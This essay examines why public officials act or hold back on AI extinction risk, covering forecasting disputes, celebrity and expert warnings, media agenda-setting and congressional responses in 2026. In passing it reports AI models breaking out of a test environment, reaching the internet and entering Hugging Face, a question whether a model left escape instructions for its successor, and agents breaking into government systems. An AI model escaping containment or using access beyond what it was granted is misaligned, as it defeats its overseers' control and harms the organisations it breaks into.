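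The lack of a good proposal is a real problem, but it is also a convenient excuse. The commentator Anton Leicht said before the 2026 midterms that many policymakers in both parties were "still hiding" because they didn't know where public opinion was heading or what specific policies to ask for (ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*). An official who is waiting for a better bill could ask her staff to draft one, but that won't get her to act if she is actually waiting for better polling.

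### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think officials should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) examines three ways to justify such an estimate. Insurers count past cases, but superintelligence has none. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. This leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no evidence that anyone's judgement is reliable on this question.

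A forecaster with an excellent record on elections and wars might still be no use for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. If certain events each have a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1% and another who says 0.01% will both look right almost every time, and it would take a very long record to tell which is more accurate. Experts also disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while people with strong general forecasting records gave 0.38%, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

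Differences of this size can change what an official ought to do. In the two-country example, racing against a rival that has paused is worth 10 minus 110 times the risk, which is more than a shared pause is worth if the risk is below about 3.6%. The AI researchers' median of 5% is above that threshold, and both of the tournament's figures are below it. Two officials with identical values could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they trust different forecasters.

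Narayanan and Kapoor also object on moral grounds. They think a government that restricts what people can do, for example by making a developer shut down a project, owes those people a justification that doesn't rest on a controversial belief reasonable people can reject.

But governments often act on hunches when the stakes are high. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, intelligence officers gave President Obama estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the compound. They ranged from about 40% to 95%, and Obama had to decide anyway. Those officers had photographs and decades of experience with similar cases, which AI forecasters lack. Even so, an official who does nothing because nobody can estimate the risk acts just as she would if she thought the risk was zero.

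An official can avoid estimating the risk by working out how much a measure would have to reduce it to justify its cost. The US government's AI testing centre gets about $10 million a year. The Department of Transportation values a life saved at roughly $13 million, so a catastrophe that killed ten million people would cost about $130 trillion. Doubling the centre's budget for a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by at least one in 13 million.

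A calculation like the one for the testing centre could justify almost anything. A lobbyist could use it to defend a rule that costs a thousand times as much and probably doesn't work. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against this kind of reasoning and point out that a policy can raise the risk as well as lower it. A ban on publishing model weights might keep dangerous tools from terrorists, or it might leave a few companies with dangerous amounts of power. An official who can't tell whether a measure would help or harm can't settle that by multiplying by $130 trillion.

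Their conclusion is much less passive than the title suggests, because they favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible. They and Rishi Bommasani have since updated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They think people and organisations will change slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They urge institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

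An official who quotes Narayanan and Kapoor to justify doing nothing has therefore misread them. People also disagree about whether resilience is enough. Hospitals that can run without computers would recover from a cyberattack, but nobody would recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control. Slow adoption is also less reassuring after the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into government systems whose operators had not adopted them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that effects will arrive gradually, society will have time to notice and adapt. But somebody who thinks they are only probably right has a reason to want some protection against sudden effects too.

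### Telling a reason from an excuse

An official with a sincere reason for opposing one measure will usually have a reason to support another. For example, if she thinks China won't pause, she should want to find out whether it might, and if she thinks the evidence is weak, she should want more research.

| Reason for opposing strict rules | What a sincere official should be willing to support |
|---|---|
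| China would carry on | Talks with Beijing, and research on how to verify a deal |
| Safety work would cost America its lead | Tests that take days, and better security against theft |
| The rules would be bad | A narrow disclosure law, or a draft of her own |
| Nobody knows how large the risk is | Funding for government testing, and compulsory incident reports |

These measures require little, and most leave a country free to race. Krishnamoorthi and Beall both passed this test at the hearing, since each wanted to beat China but also asked for something that would make sense only if American AI could be dangerous.

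Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave weaker reasons in September 2026. He said there couldn't be a moratorium on AI development without losing the edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report that Qi relays. Competition with China doesn't justify self-regulation, since an inspector can visit a laboratory without stopping its work. Johnson may have other reasons to trust the companies, or he may not think the risk is serious, in which case he isn't failing to act on a fear.

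Vance is a mixed case. That month he rejected calls to slow AI down, told Americans not to be scared, and compared the companies' requests for regulation to a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). But he also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep America ahead of China (IANS, 2026, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*). What he is prepared to put in those rules would show whether he meant it.

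Another sign that inaction is reasoned is that the official is equally sceptical about other predictions. Nobody can calculate the chance that AI will kill everyone, or the chance that China will build superintelligence first and rule the world with it. Both predictions involve a technology that doesn't exist yet. An official who dismisses extinction as speculation but treats Chinese domination as a fact doesn't object to weak evidence in general.

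An official who says the evidence isn't good enough can say what evidence would be. She might want to see a model evade its developer's controls outside a test, or two independent laboratories reproduce the same dangerous behaviour. If that happens and she keeps asking for something else, probably no evidence would have satisfied her.

Outsiders can apply these tests only to what they can see. A member of the intelligence committee may be pressing for talks with Beijing in classified meetings while telling reporters that America must win. She would fail every test on her public record, even though her private conduct would pass them all. An official can also do better on the tests than he deserves if he supports talks because they are good for trade and has never thought about losing control of AI. The tests work best on a long record, and on choices where the modest measure annoyed somebody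 whose support the official needed.

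## How do public figures shape what governments take up?

J.D. Vance said in an interview that he didn't know whether America could pause AI, and that the US government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on the subject but the Catholic Church was. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026) recalls the second remark approvingly. A year after the interview, Pope Leo XIV published a long document asking governments to regulate AI and developers to slow down. In September 2026, Vance rejected calls to slow down and told Americans not to be scared.

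An official may ask for a famous person's guidance and then not follow most of it. Other warnings have come shortly before a summit, the creation of a government institute, and the collapse of a Senate deal. Some of these events would probably have happened anyway, and the dates help identify which.

### What a famous name can do for an official

A well-known person can lend authority to an argument about machine learning. An official who can't assess the argument can still consider who is making it, and a Nobel laureate is harder to dismiss than a campaigner.

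Public figures can also give officials political cover, which works even if the official learns nothing. A Republican senator who already fears superintelligence may feel safer saying so once Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, has said it to millions of Trump's supporters. If a reporter then calls her a crank, at least a well-known figure on her own side holds the same view.

Famous people also attract media attention, which can push an issue up an official's list of priorities. And they can make a view common knowledge. When a warning leads the evening news, each official knows that her colleagues saw it too, so she can bring it up without having to explain her interest in the subject.

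One person rarely does all of this. Prince Harry attracts press coverage but has no expertise in AI, while a retired general may reassure a defence committee without making the news.

Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI found that telling parliamentarians "AI poses an extinction risk" went badly, because they would ask how and she would have to prove it without any standing as an expert. So she quoted a one-sentence 2023 statement signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, handed over the list of names, and explained who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were. As they read the list, some parliamentarians remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates," and some were uncomfortable that the people building AI had signed.

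Public figures impress legislators partly because legislators already know their names. Gates co-founded Microsoft but is no authority on whether people can control a superintelligence. Bengio is one of the most cited scientists alive, yet García Martínez had to explain who Bengio was.

One in three of the parliamentarians later supported ControlAI's campaign. But García Martínez seems to have used the list routinely, so nobody knows how many would have signed without seeing it. ControlAI could easily find out by not showing the list in a random half of its briefings.

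She also brought recent newspaper articles, and more often than not the parliamentarian asked to keep them. She thinks press coverage persuades legislators that the public cares. Researchers have studied this effect on a larger scale for more than fifty years.

### What the news can put on people's minds

In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw tested the idea that the press has little power over people's opinions but a lot of power over which subjects they have opinions about. They credit the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

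During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 randomly chosen voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who were still undecided and so presumably open to influence. Each voter named the problems they thought the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. During the same weeks, the researchers collected the political coverage from the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied nearly all of the town's political news, and sorted it into 15 categories.

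Voters' priorities closely matched the coverage. The correlation between how prominent the main issues were in major news items and how important voters considered them was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. For minor items, it was 0.979.

McCombs and Shaw tested whether voters were absorbing only the issues that their favourite candidate talked about. Among the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate, priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to news about their own side in 18 of 24 comparisons.

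McCombs and Shaw acknowledge that the correlation between news coverage and voters' priorities doesn't prove that the coverage set those priorities. Editors may have covered what their readers already cared about, and voters in 1968 had reason to worry about Vietnam regardless of what newspapers printed. The study also covered only a few issues in one university town.

In the early 1980s, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder showed residents of New Haven, Connecticut, several days of evening news to which they had secretly added stories about a particular problem. Viewers who saw extra stories about weak defences came to think defence more important. Extra stories about inflation made little difference, apparently because people were already so worried about it. Hardly anyone names AI as the country's biggest problem, so heavy coverage could in principle make people think it much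 more important.

All these people were voters, though, and officials have other sources of information. Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst reviewed the research on politicians in 2006 and found that the studies contradicted each other, and that the media seemed to affect speeches and parliamentary questions more than laws and budgets. With AI, too, a famous person's warning has usually produced more speeches than laws.

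### Hawking, Musk and ten quiet years

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned, with Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all", as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reports. That year Elon Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon". In 2018 he said AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons and asked why nobody was regulating it.

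Both men got enormous coverage and changed almost no policy. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) points out that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. The White House's main AI report of October 2016 did discuss superintelligence, but concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. When Musk urged America's state governors to regulate AI in 2017, Arizona's Doug Ducey said he was surprised, having spent his time in office getting rid of regulations.

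Public figures' authority and the attention they drew weren't enough to move governments when no AI product visibly posed the danger. The best-known AI system of 2016 played the board game Go, and a governor who fully believed Musk would still have struggled to name a product to regulate.

Musk's fear probably affected the industry most. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because he worried about what Google might build. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, and by then officials could see what he was talking about.

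### From Hinton's resignation to Bletchley Park

Geoffrey Hinton had spent decades developing the neural networks behind modern AI. In May 2023 he announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

His departure made the warning more informative. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. She guesses that a scientist like Hinton would quit and raise the alarm 60% of the time if it were dangerous, and 20% of the time if it weren't. His warning should then raise her estimate to 25%. An executive who profits from the excitement might issue the same warning 60% of the time if AI were dangerous and 50% of the time if it weren't, which should move her only to about 12%. (Hinton was 75 and said he was ready to retire anyway, so quitting was cheaper for him than it would have been for a younger colleague.)

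Later that month the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It is short enough for a politician to quote in full, and because it includes no legislative proposal, people who disagreed about policy could sign it. Besides Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the signatories included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang.

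Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, is the clearest example of a head of government who took up the subject soon after the statement appeared, but he had begun some of the work before then.

| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The British government publishes a white paper that avoids new AI laws for the time being |
| April | It announces £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI |
| 1 May | The press reports that Hinton has left Google |
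| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its sentence |
| 7 June | Britain announces that it will host a summit on AI safety |
| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

The money for the taskforce therefore can't have been a response to Hinton or the statement, and neither can Downing Street's use of the word "existential". After the meeting on 24 May, Sunak and the three company heads issued a joint statement saying they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (2023). A commenter objected to the post's title because the phrase came from the joint statement and nobody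 had quoted Sunak saying it.

That objection was fair, since Sunak himself was slow to use such language. After the Center for AI Safety's statement, he said he was "looking very carefully" at the risk of extinction, as STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports. But he talked about jobs and misuse when an interviewer asked whether he believed there was an existential risk, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. He was appearing with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had signed the statement.

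Sunak went further in October, when he quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) and credited it to hundreds of leading experts. He called a complete loss of control over AI "unlikely but extreme", and said Britain was in no rush to regulate, according to The Hindu. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand, and offered an institute to test the models instead, Computer Weekly reported.

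The statement's influence on what Sunak said as prime minister is documented. The evidence that it also led to the summit is weaker. The summit was announced eight days later, which suggests that preparations were already under way, and Sunak had his own reasons to want Britain to lead on something. The company heads had also made their case to him in person. Most likely, he wanted an AI initiative anyway, and the warnings shifted its focus towards catastrophic risk. A taskforce that might have spent its money helping Britain build AI became an institute that tests AI for dangers.

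At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed with the EU that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but none promised a law. By the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, policymakers had moved away from existential risk, a shift Brookings notes with approval. The institute outlasted the attention to existential risk because it had staff and a budget, and later governments kept it.

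Other leaders took up the subject in the same months. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates extreme risks, observes that existential risk had surprisingly reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's words in a speech to the Parliament in September 2023. An aide to President Biden told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is an AI. Biden signed an order on AI safety that autumn, though his staff had started work on it well before he saw the film.

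### Royals, Bannon and a bestseller

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks, published a more specific statement than the 2023 sentence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Like the 2023 sentence, the statement was meant to create common knowledge, in this case of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

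Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak all signed an open letter about AI safety, according to *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025). The rapper will.i.am also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counts five Nobel laureates among the signatories and describes the group as the broadest ever to sign an open letter on the subject. By July 2026, the letter had more than 71,000 signatories.

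In 2023 the same institute organised a letter asking developers to pause for six months. Silicon Valley ignored it, as Semafor reported in *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). No company stopped in response to the 2025 statement either, and no government imposed a ban. The clearest sign of the statement in a legislature is that a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders quoted it five months later.

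A statement like this probably gives officials more political cover than information. Few members of Congress will change their minds about machine learning because will.i.am signed a statement. But a Republican can point to Bannon and a Democrat to a Nobel laureate, and neither can easily call the idea a plot by the other party.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had come out a month earlier. Former officials praised it publicly, and members of Congress praised it to Soares in private. Few other effects on serving officials are documented. Sanders interviewed staff from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute for one of his videos, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act*. His bill quotes Hinton, Musk and several executives but does not mention Yudkowsky or Soares.

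The book also gave opponents material for criticism. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a blog in the alleged attacker's name had discussed the book. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". This gave officials who were considering endorsing the book another reason to wait.

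### Bannon and the Senate deal

The strongest evidence that Bannon changed a decision dates from the summer of 2025, before he signed anything. Senator Marsha Blackburn's compromise with Ted Cruz on barring state AI laws collapsed after Bannon and others angrily contacted her office. That night, according to Woolf, Bannon told the Wall Street Journal, "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade."

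Blackburn changed course almost at once after a public figure contacted her. Few episodes in AI policy connect a public figure to an official's decision so clearly. But she had other reasons to change course, since many Republican governors opposed the ban and her own state of Tennessee had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The angry messages may have changed her mind, or she may already have been looking for a reason to reverse her position.

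Bannon's influence was also closer to a threat than to political cover, because he made the compromise dangerous for a Republican to support. He could do this because the senator's voters listen to him. Repeated calls from Hinton would not have had the same effect. The compromise she dropped would have limited state laws, most of which deal with matters such as child safety, so the episode shows that Bannon can pressure a senator, but not that he has made any senator fear extinction.

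### The Pope's encyclical

Within days of his election, Pope Leo XIV called AI the biggest challenge facing humanity. On 25 May 2026 he published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal teaching. Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026) report in *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* that he demanded legal frameworks and independent oversight, said that nobody may hand irreversible, lethal decisions to AI, and attacked the concentration of power in a few companies. Most of what they describe concerns war, work and human dignity.

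Church officials soon reported results. In the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, Anthony Granado, who meets politicians on behalf of the US bishops, says everyone he talked to was excited about the Pope. Granado is not a neutral observer, and politicians tend to be polite about the Pope to a bishops' representative, just as they are polite to ControlAI.

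The dates also weaken Granado's case. The article discusses a children's online safety bill that had been stuck in the Senate since 2025 and a bill on reporting job losses from AI that two senators introduced in November 2025. Both predate the encyclical, so it can't have inspired them. Granado sees a turning point in an executive order that asks AI companies to give the government access to models that could be a security risk, but he offers no evidence that the Pope influenced it.

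The Pope's encyclical clearly got the attention of legislative staff in Minnesota, who asked the state's Catholic conference for its chaplain to lead a study group on it. Trump's cabinet was less receptive. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, more or less dismissed the encyclical as "editorializing", according to Beecher Local's *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026).

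### Sanders as a relay

Bernie Sanders is both an official and a celebrity, so he can pick up a warning from a scientist and pass it on to other politicians. The first step is well documented. In a Senate speech he said that "some very knowledgeable people" fear that AI could escape human control and threaten the human race (Congressional Record, GovInfo). An article from his Senate office, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, names Hinton as one of them. In April 2026 he hosted American and Chinese researchers for a 75-minute panel livestreamed from the Capitol (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, 2026).

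His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from March, is unusual evidence because it cites its sources. The bill would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that, among other things, require government approval of AI products before release. Its opening findings quote Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes us out, Musk's remarks about the demon and nuclear weapons, the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement.

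Many of these witnesses are people Sanders has spent his career attacking, and the bill gives the net worth of five of them. He treats their warnings as admissions, which are hard for AI companies to dismiss because their own leaders made them. This is evidence only that the warnings were useful to him, since he could have decided to oppose the industry first and had his staff look for quotations afterwards. His interviews and panels suggest that he did listen to the scientists, but nobody outside his office can say whether he did so before making that decision.

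Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a data centre moratorium in late 2025, and most of the Democrats whom reporters asked about it rejected the idea. By August 2026, candidates from both parties wanted pauses in their own states, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Sanders may have influenced them, but they could also have been responding to people living near planned data centres, who were already objecting to the noise and the electricity bills. Even if he did influence them, other politicians took up only the popular part of his position. Democrats hoping to run for president in 2028 avoided his call to pause AI itself, and Senator Mark Warner had called a moratorium "idiocy" because he thought China would move faster.

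Sanders had been quoting Hinton to the Senate for months by the time he and Rep. Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026 and Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic with a public warning.

### The people who say not to worry

Public figures can also give officials a reason not to act. A week after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on AI risk in 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the fear of AI a moral panic, and argued that people who sincerely feared it were providing cover for companies that wanted regulation to keep out competitors.

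Andreessen can lend authority too, because he co-wrote one of the first popular web browsers and has made billions from investing in technology companies. An official who finds superintelligence far-fetched can quote him as García Martínez quotes Hinton. Later, his firm and its co-founders also helped fund the super PACs that opposed state AI laws.

David Sacks's influence is easier to document than Hinton's or the Pope's because, as Trump's AI adviser, he helped write the administration's AI policy. He was one of three officials whose names appeared on the AI Action Plan in July 2025, and the December order against state AI laws directed him to help prepare a bill that would override them. But he can't be credited with all of the policy, because the Republican Party had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's AI order, months before Trump gave Sacks the job.

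Andreessen also has an easier task than Hinton, because a new law can be blocked at many points in Congress and he needs to succeed at only one.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Kayser-Bril, writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the harms of automated decisions, thinks the alarm about AI has benefited the industry. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies found a better tactic by talking about enormous future dangers, which made discrimination and deepfakes look minor and made the companies seem like the only people who could control their creations. He notes that no executive who signed the 2023 pause letter actually paused. Within seconds of repeating the extinction warning, von der Leyen praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had agreed to in the United States.

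Sunak's record fits this argument uncomfortably well. He met three company heads, warned about extinction, declined to regulate, and thanked the companies for early access to their models. That outcome would have suited an executive who wanted to keep fear of AI from hurting his business.

But Sunak's government had already decided against new AI laws in March 2023, before he met them. The charge also fails to explain why so few technology companies warned of extinction. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. If such warnings were good for business, Huang would have had reason to make them too, since Nvidia sells the chips. Nor does the charge explain why Hinton left a company to give the warning, or why Bengio gave it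 when he doesn't run a company.

García Martínez hears this objection from parliamentarians and calls it fair. The hypothetical official who moved from 10% to 12% after an executive's warning gave that warning about the right weight. An executive's motives matter much more when he or she recommends rules. A company head may sincerely fear extinction and still prefer a law that his company can afford to follow but a smaller rival can't.

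Kayser-Bril also complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. *Nature* made the same complaint in a 2023 editorial, and a House of Lords committee found apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they mustn't distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. In two of the experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.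 They didn't consistently make people less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People in every group rated these harms as more likely than extinction.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who saw the extinction headlines expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

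So the public can worry about two things at once, but a government department may not be able to address both, because its budget and its minister's time are limited. The EU's AI Act, agreed in December 2023, covers discrimination in hiring as well as the most powerful models. Britain planned to cover a similar range. When Sunak announced the institute, he said it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. The change came weeks after Trump took office, so it may have had more to do with US politics than with concern about extinction, but people who had worried that the institute would stop paying attention to their concerns were right.

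### When the messenger belongs to a party

Sanders attracts press coverage, but he is a socialist whom many Republicans strongly dislike. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argued in 2021 that Republican voters had grown more sceptical about climate change partly because the news kept showing them Democrats who warned about it. If the same happens with AI, each Sanders speech on the subject could make it harder for a Republican official to say she agrees with him.

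Some people who fear extinction from AI are already uneasy about their allies. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* quotes Phil Hazelden, a programmer who went to a joint protest in Britain and found a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he didn't want to support. AI risk groups and the Sanders camp have sometimes backed rival candidates in Democratic primaries. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money on both sides had polarised the field, so policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or push back against.

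No one like Bannon ever warned Republicans about climate change, though. Republicans who would switch off a Sanders video can hear much the same fear of superintelligence on Bannon's *War Room*. Joe Allen, a contributor to the show, told Woolf that people look to politicians for "social proof" of what to think. Allen contrasted Trump's friendliness towards technology executives with the warnings of Blackburn, Richard Blumenthal and Marjorie Taylor Greene.

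In 2026 Bannon, Sanders, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader endorsed the same declaration on AI, whose priorities include "Keeping Humans In Charge". Such broad support gives nervous officials of either party strong political cover. But a phrase that all four can accept is too general to help them choose which bill to vote for, and several of the declaration's endorsers don't share the fear of extinction.

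## Did officials act when the warnings became public in 2026?

If officials fail to act on AI mainly because they are afraid to speak, they should act once speaking becomes safe. The year 2026 is a rough test of that idea. In September, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action on AI within a few days of each other. The test is rough because AI systems had also broken into other organisations' computers that summer, and an election was two months away.

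### Mythos and the spring

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model so good at finding flaws in software that the company let only selected customers use it. More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unfixed, according to a letter on Rep. Latta's website. An attacker with a similar model could use such flaws against banks or government agencies.

Nine days later a House subcommittee held the roundtable at which Rep. Eli Crane asked whether we might be engineering our own destruction in the AI race. Many members openly worried about Mythos, according to Rep. Dave Min's office, but they agreed on little else. Min, a California Democrat, feared that AI would hurt voters so badly that "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". Rep. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts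 could attract AI firms. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told members he didn't think AI would kill us, though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

In mid-May Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, led a bipartisan group of House members in writing to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026) puts their number at 35, and Axios' *AI+ Government* at 32. They argued that the lesson of Mythos was "not limited to cybersecurity or to just one company", because its hacking ability was one example of broader advances in coding, reasoning and tool use. People who fear losing control of AI worry about the same advances. But the members asked for much less than their diagnosis seems to call for: a response plan from agencies and industry, and a voluntary framework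 to give more defenders access to such models.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also wrote to the administration that week. He praised its handling of Mythos and asked for a focused approach to national security risks, according to his office's *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026).

The White House was already considering an executive order, but disagreements inside the administration had delayed it, according to Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026). Newsday reports that President Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text. He told reporters that America was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". In June he signed a revised version without a ceremony. It encourages developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, access to advanced models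 30 days before release. The period in earlier drafts was 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump approved the shorter period even though members of both parties had put their concern in writing.

In August the government introduced a voluntary security review for new models, which the Commerce Department manages. The White House gave a few companies an outline of the framework but didn't publish the details. More than two dozen advocacy groups asked it to publish them, and another group, Protect Democracy, sued to get them, as LaCasse reports. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress couldn't turn the framework into law without seeing it. Several senators had already asked what legal authority the administration was using to restrict access to AI models. A month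 before anyone in Congress had heard of Jacob Coxon, they wrote in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) that they supported action to "mitigate risks posed by misalignment", meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

### A summer of break-ins

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, connected to the internet and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The incident was itself a small loss of control, so a member of Congress could be alarmed by it without believing any theory about superintelligence.

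In *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), the campaign group Public Citizen called the incident "a historic inflection point" and asked for an immediate investigation. House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, 2026). They also wanted AI company chiefs to testify under oath, but Democrats were in the minority, so only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange it.

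On 23 July, a bipartisan group in the House introduced a bill on audits and transparency reports for the most advanced developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By late summer, dozens of members of Congress had gone on record with concerns about advanced AI and at least one relevant bill had been introduced, but Congress had not passed any legislation on the subject.

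### Coxon's week

On 8 September Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Solender reports that he had been there only four months, after working at OpenAI, and gave up his Anthropic shares to leave. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Several colleagues still at Anthropic backed him. The most senior, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many people took this for a blunder or a marketing stunt, since the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

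People who followed the subject had heard all of this before. Geoffrey Hinton had given similar odds for years, but a post with that many views made the warning common knowledge in Congress.

Many members of Congress spoke up within three days. Rep. Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, told Solender that Congress should "act with urgency". Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. By the following Monday, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, was demanding a classified briefing for all senators on subjects including how companies test advanced models. "If Trump does not act, Congress must," he said, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Bernie Sanders invited colleagues of both parties to a closed briefing with Hinton and two other researchers.

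The senators with the most power to pass a law said the least in public. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, began negotiating a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Cruz had spent the summer of 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI, and Thune, as majority leader, decided what the Senate voted on. According to LaCasse, people who knew about the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for them. This is the best evidence that his warning moved anyone with real power towards a law. The same people thought the bill could appear within a week and was the only realistic chance of passing something before the election. In mid-September, eNCA reported that senators from both parties were working on a bill, presumably the same one, that would make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them. Nobody had yet published a text.

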